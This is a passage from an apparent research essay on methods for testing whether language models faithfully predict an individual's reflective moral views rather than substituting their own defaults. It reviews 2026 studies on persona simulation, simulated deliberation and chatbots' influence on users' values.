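An edit test changes one of a person's commitments and keeps everything else about them the same. The researcher first lists the questions whose answers ought to depend on that commitment. For Ana's belief about promises to the dead, these might include the will, the letter and a secret a patient asked her to keep. Her views on the death penalty and eating meat should not depend on that belief. The researcher then reverses the belief in her profile, runs every question again, and checks whether only the dependent conclusions change, and in the expected direction.

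*Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure for simulated shoppers and viewers. It breaks a decision into steps, then reverses or weakens one trait while keeping the other traits and available options fixed. If the output at a step changes, the trait is relevant to that step. The same procedure could show where an extrapolation loses a commitment. For example, editing Ana's belief might change the model's summary of her but not the arguments it chooses or its verdict.

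Passing the test shows that the model connects the commitment to the right conclusions, but the model may still give the commitment less weight than Ana does. For example, reversing her belief might move the prediction about the will from 48 to 55, which is in the right direction but perhaps only a tenth as far as it should move. The researcher would need Ana's own answers, or Clara's, to know the right distance.

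Commitments are also hard to edit cleanly. If the profile now states that promises lapse at death but still describes the two-day trip with the letter, the model has contradictory evidence and may reasonably give an answer between the two, so the researcher has to edit every passage that expresses the belief. The edit can also reasonably change answers to other questions. Someone who thinks promises lapse at death may be a little less likely to visit graves, so the list of unaffected questions should include only those with no plausible connection to the belief.

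The rest of the profile can change how much one edit matters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses matched edits to measure this, and distinguishes cases where all effects weaken from cases where their relation to one another changes. It also notes that a weaker effect doesn't make the full profile a worse guide to the person. A sentence about promises could reasonably matter less in a 50-page profile than in a two-line one, because the longer profile contains more evidence. But if Ana's belief about promises has less effect while her Catholicism has as much as before, the model may be inferring her views from her religious group.

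### Comparing each prediction with everyone's answers

A study of how language models describe themselves suggests another test that would work for people. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then compared each model's predictions with its measured behaviour across different subjects or situations.

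When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself worked just as well. The models apparently had a fair idea of how AI systems behave but little special knowledge of themselves. Without the comparison to other models, a reader might have taken the 0.27 as evidence of modest self-knowledge.

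To use this design for people, a researcher would predict 20 people's answers to the same set of questions, then compare every set of predictions with every person's real answers. This gives 400 correlations, of which 20 compare a person with their own predictions. The measure of interest is:

personal advantage = average correlation with the person's own answers − average correlation with other people's answers

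If the model's predictions for Ana correlate at 0.60 with her answers and 0.58 with everyone else's, they capture a good deal of what people have in common but very little that is specific to Ana. The researcher can also ask the model what "a thoughtful person" would conclude and check whether those answers fit Ana just as well as the predictions made for her.

Blandfort and Pawar also checked how much of the reliably measured variation was specific to a model. It was only about 4% on tests of capability, because the same subjects were hard for all the models, but about 97% on one set of tests of agents' behaviour. A small personal advantage is therefore weak evidence of failure on questions where people end up agreeing. Before concluding that the model failed, a researcher should check that the 20 people still disagree after deliberating and that their answers are stable when they answer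 again.

A correlation can miss errors in the overall level of the answers. Given only a description of the situation, models rated their own harmful behaviour 0.15 lower on a 0-to-1 scale than that of a generic AI agent. Naming Ana might similarly make every answer about her a little more sentimental without helping the model identify the questions on which she is unusual.

### Why dependence on the profile is not accuracy

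*UXBench Pro* tested how a model that judges replies responds to user profiles. Reversing all seven characteristics in a profile changed the model's accuracy by 7.26 percentage points, while adding a meaningless placeholder changed it by only 0.1. But a stricter test of whether the model responded appropriately to a user's technical skill found no significant effect. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to the content of profiles but doesn't necessarily interpret every part correctly.

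Using the right person's information can also make an answer worse. When Liu and colleagues gave a model up to ten of a user's own records, average quality was higher than with an empty profile, but 31.7% of individual outputs were worse.

Dependence and accuracy can therefore occur in four combinations. In these invented examples, the model's default is 55.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
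| **Depends on the profile** | Ana stands at 20 and the model predicts 22. It has used her commitments well. | Ana stands at 20 and the model predicts 85, because it takes her work with the sick as a sign that the living come first. |
| **Does not depend on the profile** | Another person stands at 55 and the model predicts 55. It would have given this answer to anyone. | Ana stands at 20 and the model predicts 55. This is substitution. |

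An accurate answer that doesn't depend on the profile is the hardest to judge, because you can't tell from one person's result whether the model used their profile or its default happened to match their view. Editing the commitment behind that view would help. If the prediction stays at 55 after the edit, the model probably relied on its default, and it will be wrong about the next person who disagrees with that default.

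An inaccurate answer that depends on the profile can be more harmful than substitution. A prediction of 85 is further from Ana's view than the default is, and the model will probably support it with details from her life. Someone who checked only whether the profile changed the answer would count this prediction as a success.

It makes sense to test for dependence first, because this doesn't require real people to deliberate. If the model treats Ana, Ben, Clara and Minh alike, there is little point in spending a month finding out what each of them would conclude, unless there is reason to think they would agree. If it treats them differently, their own answers are needed to check whether the differences are right.

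### A minimal protocol

A small study could start with 20 people in ten pairs. The two people in each pair would have similar demographics but at least one opposing commitment, and some people from different pairs would share a commitment despite different backgrounds. Everyone would give the same kind of interview, answer ten moral questions, deliberate for a month in a way they accept, and answer again. Most of the questions should divide people, but the set should include a few that nearly everyone agrees on, to check that the model doesn't invent disagreements. Like Blandfort and Pawar, the researchers should fix their main claims and set aside the final test questions before they score any predictions.

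The model's predictions then need several baselines: its answers with an empty profile, its answers with only demographic facts, its answers with the profile of the other member of the pair, the average answer of the other participants, and each person's own answer from before the deliberation. The last may be hard to beat, because many people will change little in a month. A model that can't beat it has shown no ability to predict the effects of reflection, even if it describes people's present views well. Asking everyone again a week after the deliberation would show how much their answers vary anyway.

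The researchers should run every prompt about ten times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose repeated predictions for one person have a standard deviation of 8 points. With a single run each, the difference between Ana and Ben has a standard error of 11.3 points (8 × √2), so the 10-point gap in the example could easily be noise. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 3.6 points, and the same gap is fairly convincing. More runs measure the model's predictions more precisely, but they don't add evidence about Ana.

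A permutation test can then show whether the predictions fit the people they were made for better than they fit other participants. The researchers calculate the average error, then repeatedly shuffle the predictions among the participants and recalculate it. Each person's ten predictions should stay together in a shuffle, since one person's answers are related. If only 12 of 10,000 shuffles give an error as small as the original, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

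A model could still pass by using stereotypes if the test shuffled predictions among everyone. The more demanding version swaps predictions only within the ten pairs, whose members have similar backgrounds. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is low enough to be useful. A model that passes must have picked up something about people like Ana and Clara beyond their demographics.

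Finally, blind judges should try to match the plainly rewritten extrapolations to the participants. The best judges would be people who know the participants. If the researchers also use language models as judges, they should choose models from outside the tested model's family, because a related model may share its defaults and rate the same generic conclusion as plausible for Ana. The judges should see the options in more than one order, since reversing the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons in *UXBench Pro*. They should also separately try to match the participants' real conclusions, rewritten in the same way. If they match only 12 of the 20 real conclusions correctly, a model with 11 correctly matched extrapolations has done about as well as the test can measure.

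## When the same conclusion for different people could be correct

A test that looks for differences between people will penalise a model that is right to give them the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben would both decide, once they knew enough and had thought carefully, that the executor should pay for a simple grave and spend the rest on bed nets. A model that predicts this for both is correct, even if it would have given the same answer with an empty profile. If informed reflection generally leads people to the same views, we should expect a good model's extrapolations to be uniform.

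This objection depends on two claims: that Ana and Ben would converge on this question, and that they would converge on the model's default. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second. If there is an even chance that they would converge, and an even chance that the default is where they would do so, there is only a one-in-four chance that the objection justifies giving them the same answer.

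### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would want the same things. He reasoned that people who disagree about what there is reason to do treat the question as having a single answer, which makes sense only if fully rational people would converge. He also pointed out that moral argument has often produced agreement, as it did about slavery. Smith has since given up his original defence, but others reach similar conclusions in different ways. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can expect careful thinkers to get closer to those facts. Derek Parfit, for example, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree.

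Yudkowsky hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would agree enough to guide a powerful machine. According to Arbital's article, it would be suspicious if an extrapolation found no shared wish to avoid being killed by a machine, but where wishes don't cohere, the machine should leave the matter alone. The article calls it unlikely that all human beings are asking the same moral questions. It also warns against redefining extrapolation repeatedly until the answers agree, because the version that finally produces agreement may just have flaws that nobody can see.

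Arbital compares moral disagreement to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept a figure halfway between their estimates, but both might accept the result of an experiment. Likewise, the usual compromise about the grave lies between Ana's view and Ben's, but that gives neither of them a reason to believe it.

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) gives a reason to doubt convergence. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if they could arrive at it by sound deliberation from motivations they already have. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character whose family insists he has a reason to join the army, although he hates everything about military life. If nothing Owen cares about could lead him there, Williams thought, the family's claim is false. Similarly, Ben might have no motivation from which he could reason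 his way to impartial concern for strangers. Williams accepted that imagination can create new motivations, so his view allows convergence but doesn't guarantee it.

Sharon Street goes further, arguing that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own values. On this constructivist view, people who start with different values can end with different ones without anyone making a mistake. She defends the possibility of an "ideally coherent" Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and reasons without error. Humans might still agree on a great deal because they share an evolved psychology, but reasoning alone would not guarantee agreement.

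Philosophers' disagreements also count against easy convergence. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, roughly a third favoured each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, the three main families of moral theory. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers are far from fully informed and build careers partly by disagreeing. People who accept different theories can also agree about most cases. Nearly everyone would probably converge on some questions, such as whether the executor may keep the money, but it is quite uncertain whether they would agree about the grave. An extrapolator therefore needs evidence about the particular question.

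### Signs that separate convergence from substitution

If a model's prediction that Ana and Ben would come to agree is based on how each would reason, its account should start with their disagreement, and the arguments should resolve it. To test this, a researcher could ask the model for a prediction at each stage of the imagined reflection, then repeat the process with neutral text in place of the arguments. This table shows invented gaps between the predictions for Ana and Ben, on a scale from 0 to 100.

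| What the model does | Gap at the start | Gap after the arguments | Gap after neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the arguments bring them together | 60 | 5 | 57 |
| Ignores their profiles | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Drifts to its default | 60 | 5 | 8 |

A researcher who looked only at the final gap could not tell these models apart. Even the first pattern is incomplete evidence, because the model may have picked one-sided arguments or made both people too easy to persuade.

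Simulated debates have produced something close to drift. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six simulated Koreans debate public policy for three rounds, and privately asked each one to choose between two positions. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together whether they had started all on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. For five of the six models, groups whose members couldn't see one another's contributions ended in nearly the same place as when they could. A reader of the debates could easily have taken the result for convergence, because the transcripts were respectful and gave reasons for both sides.

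Someone who believes in convergence could reply that each simulated citizen had reasoned its way to the right answer alone, because the citizens wrote out arguments in both conditions, and asking them again without letting them write anything left the rooms near an even split. But a one-line reminder of a citizen's starting position sharply reduced the movement. Arguments good enough to bring informed people together shouldn't lose so much of their force because of a reminder.

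Another check is to compare models with different defaults. If one model favours the nets and another favours keeping the promise, but both predict that Ana would reach the same view on reflection, neither default can easily explain the result. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested a simpler version, in which the models gave their own moral judgments. He gave 100 moral scenarios to five frontier models in an "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before answering. He measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

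| Scenarios | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The 21 on which models disagreed in instant mode | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| The other 79 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Most of the agreement therefore existed before the models did any visible reasoning. Reasoning may also narrow disagreement, since the average number of model pairs that agreed on the 21 disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur chose those scenarios because the models had disagreed in instant mode, so chance variation alone would make some models agree on a second try. The same effect could explain the four new disagreements among the other 79 scenarios. Madur treats the narrowing as suggestive, since the 95% confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36.

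Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. These results can't show what long reflection would do.

Madur also asked the models to name the ethical framework behind each verdict. Switching modes changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named framework in 9% to 19%. If the stated reason changes and the verdict doesn't, the reason may not be producing the verdict. But the named framework also varied in 4% to 22% of scenarios when Madur repeated a prompt in the same mode, so much of the difference could be noise.

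Agreement between models is weak evidence because companies train them on similar text and in similar ways. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight models read posts from the Change My View forum and judge whether a reply had changed the poster's mind. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the actual outcomes ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and they agreed with one another considerably more. Replies that introduced new material tended to persuade people, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If several models predict that the same argument would win Ana over, they may all be making the same mistake about what persuades people.

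A more direct check is to compare the reasons given at each step. People with different values who reach the same conclusion will probably do so for different reasons. Ana might accept the nets because she decides that the dead man would have released his executor from the promise, and Ben because the heirs, who now own the money, consent. If the model has both of them reason that autonomy and well-being should be balanced, it has probably given them its own reasoning. A researcher could show Ana each step separately, without the conclusion, and ask whether she accepts that step.

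Models tend to explain moral choices in similar terms. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Other language models sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People appeal to law and social order at stage 4, and to social contracts, rights and universal principles at stages 5 and 6. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4 and about 20% at the top two stages, but 86% of the models' explanations fell into the top two. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

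Kohlberg believed that people move up these stages as they mature, so a defender of convergence could say the models reason as we all would if we matured enough. Kasat and colleagues suspect instead that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They report that some models gave high-stage explanations for choices more typical of a lower stage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone at any stage can defend either choice. Two stage 5 explanations can also use different arguments and reach opposite verdicts, so the similar scores don't show that the models gave the same argument every time.

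The study is still a warning about how models write other people's reflection. Ana may think of the promise as loyalty to a particular man who trusted someone. A model that habitually explains moral choices through rights and universal principles could easily restate this as a concern for human dignity. Her view would then be easy to reconcile with Ben's, because many considerations can satisfy a concern for dignity.

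### Real deliberation as a check

Observing people who actually reflect would give better evidence of whether their views converge than any feature of the model's reasoning. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, then survey them again after they have read balanced briefing materials, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) drew on four American polls covering 65 proposals about taxes, voting, climate and chatbots. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is some support for convergence, but most of the disagreement remained. A longer process might bring people closer together, or expose differences that a short event had hidden.

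Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the same proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The proposals that gained or lost support in the conversations had tended to do the same in the polls. But the gap between the parties didn't shrink, and the six models had similar influence. Real people who discussed an issue with a model therefore showed no sign of the agreement that simulated citizens readily reach.

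Jang and colleagues tested simulated deliberation against a real poll. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 simulated panel members from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. They gave the simulated members summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The figures are the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

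| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Simulated panels (range across six models) | 29%–89% | 34%–63% | 31%–49% |

Every simulated panel ended with a majority for halting construction, although all six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. Telling the simulated members their real counterparts' first answers brought the final figures closer to the real panel's, mostly because the simulated members stayed on the side they were given. The comparison is a little unfair, since the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators, and five facts make a limited profile. The real panel's total stayed stable, but many members might have switched in opposite directions. The organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so outsiders can't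 check this.

In one experiment, Jang and colleagues gave each simulated member an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. When the prompt presented the argument as the member's own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched sides, depending on the model. An extrapolator that writes Ana's reflection in her own voice does something similar. Once the model has written "I see now that the children matter more" as Ana's thought, it will probably have her act on it.

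Predictions for individuals over short periods have also been poor. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated every participant. When the models had to guess a person's initial view, they failed to predict the later one. When they were given the initial view, their average error was 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, but simply predicting that the view won't change also works fairly well. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise found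 that simulated versions of 341 people were more easily swayed by others' opinions than the people themselves.

Data on change over years exist, but researchers have used them for other purposes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses earlier answers from a Dutch panel to predict later answers to other questions, which doesn't test whether a model can foresee a change of mind. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) forecasts how values change, but for groups rather than individuals. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) draws on an American panel surveyed six times between 1986 and 2019, and describes simulating such long-term studies as an unsolved problem.

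No published study appears to have tested whether a model can predict how a particular person's moral views change through long reflection. This is a serious gap, because a model that predicts people's present answers well may still be unable to predict how those answers will change. Suppose people's present views have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a year of reflection shifts them by amounts that have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to their starting views. A model that predicts everyone's present view exactly, but none of the change, will still produce predictions that correlate with their later views at 25/√(25² + 10²), or 0.93.

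People who agree now can also change their views in different ways, as Ana and Ben might if the heirs consented to the nets. A model could predict both of their present answers perfectly from their backgrounds without identifying the reasons for either.

Deliberative polls could supply some of the missing evidence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses survey answers from before and after three such events, some of which had control groups. A model could use each participant's first survey to predict how their answers would change, and the control groups, who took the same surveys, would show how much answers change without deliberation. But the polls mostly concern public policy, and someone has to choose the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that other traditions may not share its assumptions. Ana, for example,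 might not think a weekend of discussion with strangers is the best way to work out her duties to the dead.

### Asking the person to endorse the result

Without a record of real reflection, we can show Ana the extrapolation and ask whether she agrees, but she may agree only because the model persuaded her.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how large and lasting such influence can be. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with GPT-4o before judging it again. Half talked to a version that reasoned from moral rules, and half to one that reasoned from consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. A harmful act produced the better outcome in ten of the dilemmas but not in the other ten, so the researchers could score people's reluctance to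 do harm separately from their concern for good outcomes.

This table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

| | Before | Just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score (higher with the rule-based model) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-based score (higher with the outcome-based model) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects, and more than half of each remained after two weeks. Memory may explain some of that persistence, since participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who talked to no model. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised rule-based scores by 0.77 standard deviations and the outcome-based model raised outcome-based scores by 0.67. Higher rule-based scores were in turn associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11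 proposed policies, on subjects such as vaccination and assisted dying, even though the models' only task was to discuss the dilemmas.

The researchers built these models to promote a moral theory, but most chatbots have no such instruction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* tested something closer to ordinary use. Its 200 American participants advised strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. Those who talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference came mainly from values such as achievement and power, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

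How favourably participants rated the model did not significantly predict how much their values had shifted, so Ana's impression that a model had been fair and helpful would tell us little about whether it had influenced her. *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests measuring people's values before the interaction, measuring them independently of the model, or waiting and measuring again. Waiting might be enough after a neutral conversation, but it is less likely to be enough after an extrapolation, because an extrapolation is an argument for a particular answer to the question Ana will face again, much like the models' arguments in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

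It would be safer to record Ana's own reflection before she sees the model's output, so that the output can't influence her. She could deliberate for a month, as in the tests of contrasting people, and a researcher could then compare her conclusion with the model's prediction.

If the model's conclusion differs from the person's, the model isn't necessarily wrong, since it may have considered an argument that never occurred to her. Someone could then show her that argument and the best reply to it, without revealing which conclusion the model drew. If she changes her mind, that is better evidence for the model's extrapolation of her values than her approval of a finished answer, though the choice of argument still influences her.

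Researchers could also measure how well endorsement indicates accuracy by showing some participants an extrapolation written for somebody else, and telling them so afterwards. Suppose 80% of people endorse an accurate extrapolation, but 70% also endorse an inaccurate one. If Ana's extrapolation had a 50% chance of being accurate, her endorsement would raise that to only 53% (0.8/1.5). If just 20% endorsed an inaccurate one, her endorsement would raise it to 80%. Endorsement of a balanced compromise that offends nobody is probably weak evidence, closer to the first case.

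## Ways to keep the person's own commitments in the result

Ana may agree with an extrapolation of her values because it matches them or because reading it changed them. It is therefore better to protect her commitments while the model is producing the answer than to rely on her agreement afterward. Researchers have proposed ways to do this at nearly every stage, but they have tested them on opinions, purchases and everyday advice rather than on long reflection.

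### Asking about what the conclusion turns on

To find out what Ana would think about the will, a model could ask whether she would break a promise to a living friend to save a child. She believes promises to the dead are as binding as promises to the living, so her answer would nearly settle the matter. The model would usually learn less by asking her to describe herself.

General information about a person can add little. Suchecki and Florès cite another analysis of digital twins, in which twins based on 500 of a person's own survey answers were no more accurate than twins based on demographics alone. Interviews on topics close to the test questions have helped more.

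In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used the same survey to predict whether people would buy products at a given price. A language model read the purchase questions, suggested six traits that might matter, and found each person's relevant survey answers. The researchers kept a trait only if adding its evidence improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. This left two traits, spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands, which together drew on just seven survey questions.

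Replacing the full survey with this evidence and a rule for using it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% for 30 new people and 20 new products. When the researchers scored the predictions against a later survey, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Larger models that read the full survey did no better. The gains are modest, since guessing would give 50% and people repeated their own answers 85% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from the rule, which the researchers developed using other people's purchase answers.

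A model can choose its questions in a similar way. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained a model on many people's past answers, then had it simulate a new person's possible answers to each candidate question. It asked the question with the largest expected gain:

expected gain = present uncertainty about the target − average uncertainty after the answer

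Choosing questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty beat simpler methods in opinion polling and student assessment. The uncertainty can be about the person's final conclusion. If the model gives a 50% chance that Ana would uphold the will, it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that she would break the promise to her living friend lowers that chance to 10%, and learning that she wouldn't raises it to 90%. Either answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. A question about local charities might have an equally unpredictable answer and still gain nothing, because the answer wouldn't affect the prediction about the will.

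A bad prior could still lead the model to skip this question, so it would be safer for the model to ask any question whose answer could reverse the conclusion, even if that answer is unlikely.

All this takes Ana's time, and it is impossible if she is unconscious or dead. The questions can also influence her. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new situations people usually form preferences by reflecting, rather than recalling ones they already had. Her answers may then show something about how she reflects, but the wording of the questions will also have affected them.

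### Using an explicit value profile

A model can also work from a written description of Ana's values instead of inferring them from her life story each time. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models turned people's past ratings into short descriptions of their values. These descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings, more than demographics contained. Ana could read such a description, correct it and add her view of promises to the dead.

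Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a more standardised profile based on the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. They took 152 contrasting profiles from 959 Americans who completed a 57-item questionnaire. For each request for advice, a classifier rated every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method scored each value by multiplying this rating by how much the person prioritised the value relative to their own average, then selected the two values with the highest scores. The prompt asked the model to follow these two values and also named relevant values the person cared less about.

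Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The table shows how well the resulting ranking matched the person's own, along with a model's rating of the reply's logic.

| Information or method | Rank correlation with the person's values | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
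| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus changes to the model's internal activity | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Choosing the relevant values therefore worked better than supplying all of them. The strongest methods lowered the logic scores, though human readers' scores fell less for the method with extra training, from 4.10 to 3.88. Readers also noticed less of the personalisation. When the prompt named selected values, their ratings of how strongly the replies expressed those values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

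The methods worked least well for people who prioritised self-enhancement values, such as power, status, achievement and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If so, a value profile helps least when a person's values are furthest from the model's defaults, which is also when substituting those defaults does the most damage.

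The selection step can also bring back the model's default. Suppose Ana scores 1.0 on dependability, 0.9 on tradition and 0.6 on concern for everyone's welfare. If the classifier rates their relevance to the will as 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.0, 0.45 and 0.6, so it selects dependability and concern for welfare. But if it treats the will as only a question of welfare and tradition and rates dependability 0, her highest score has no effect. The same classifier rates relevance for everyone, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that a situation may raise different values for different people.

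Nineteen broad values also can't express everything that matters to Ana. She and Clara, the nurse who thinks promises lapse at death, might have identical scores. The study measured whether replies expressed a person's values, not whether they predicted the person's choices, so a reply could praise dependability and still recommend the nets. Value profiles are sensitive data too, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use them to write messages meant to manipulate the person.

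### Asking for a third-person prediction

An easier remedy is to reword the question. A user can ask for advice ("What should I do?"), role-play ("Answer as Ana") or a prediction ("How would Ana answer?"). Wedgwood and colleagues compared similar wordings in their study of national values. The table shows how much closer each wording brought a model's answers to those of people in the country, compared with its default answers. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

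| Model | User says where they are from | Model answers as someone from there | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Predictions came closest for three of the four models, but for Claude the wording made almost no difference. The small gains in the first column aren't necessarily failures, because those prompts didn't ask the model to adopt the user's views. Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks, because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

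The gains were largest on religion, where national differences are well known, and small or absent on trust in institutions. They also varied by country. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction helped a good deal for Jordan, Egypt and India but improved its answers by only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's predictions for both countries were worse than its default answers. Models seem to capture broad contrasts more easily than fine ones, which makes it hard to tell Ana from Clara. Asking a model to predict Ana's answer might make it rely more on her Catholicism.

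Still, the change takes almost no effort and can make an extrapolation easier to check. Researchers could observe the answer to "What would Ana say after a month of reading both sides and talking to people she trusts?", whereas asking "What is the wisest conclusion for someone like Ana?" is close to asking the model for its own opinion.

### Building stable differences into the simulation

Changing how a model simulates people can also reduce its tendency to make them too typical of their groups. Bang and colleagues propose latent-predisposition personas, which give each simulated person lasting individual traits: a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and a position on each issue relative to their party, such as "somewhat more conservative". People with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often.

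The method then sharpens the answers, so that a person who leans towards one option nearly always chooses it. Finally, it adjusts the totals to match published survey results, overall or within each party. With the Qwen model, simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of cases when asked twice, close to the 8.1% for real people. When the researchers compared methods at similar levels of consistency, this one best reproduced the correlations between opinions for both open models on all three surveys. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it matched overall survey totals better than the alternatives did (an error of 2.47 against 3.91) but matched the totals for each party less well (2.22 against 1.91).

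The method still draws these differences at random, so they wouldn't be Ana's own. Suchecki and Florès argue that departures from a profile should reproduce the variation observed in real people, including its stability over time, rather than be arbitrary noise. For Ana, the natural change would be to replace the random departures with ones from her record, such as "much stricter about promises to the dead than most people who share your faith". No one seems to have tested this.

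Two features of the method would need care. Bang and colleagues found that a stated departure on one issue did not carry over to issues the prompt didn't mention, so telling the model that Ana is unusual about the death penalty probably wouldn't help with the will. Sharpening could also make a prediction about one person overconfident. It raises each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results, which turns a 60% chance into about 94%. This can make a simulated person suitably consistent, but it hides the model's ignorance about Ana if that is what the 60% reflects.

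Changing the model itself could also help, since post-training often makes models worse at predicting unusual answers. But fine-tuning on people's survey answers has sometimes made simulations more varied without making them more accurate for individuals.

### Reasoning with the person

Ana could also take part in the extrapolation as it develops. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers an advisor that keeps one model of who its user is now and another of who they want to become, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them.

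Such an advisor faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose Ana promised a dying patient that she would visit his brother every month. After a tiring winter, she tells the advisor she doesn't think promises to the dead are binding. The advisor may have misunderstood her all along, she may have changed her mind, or she may still believe such promises are binding and be making excuses. An advisor that "drops anchor" and insists on her old values could stop her from changing, while one that "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever she says today could help her abandon a commitment she still has.

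Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user question each other and give reasons. The advisor can challenge the user but can't overrule her. It might ask whether Ana ever held the belief, what she felt when she missed a visit, and whether she has kept other promises that seemed too demanding. If she says she never believed it, the advisor's model was probably wrong, while saying she no longer believes it suggests a change in her view. A sudden, poorly explained reversal requires more justification than a small change. If the evidence remains unclear, the advisor leaves its models as they are and waits.

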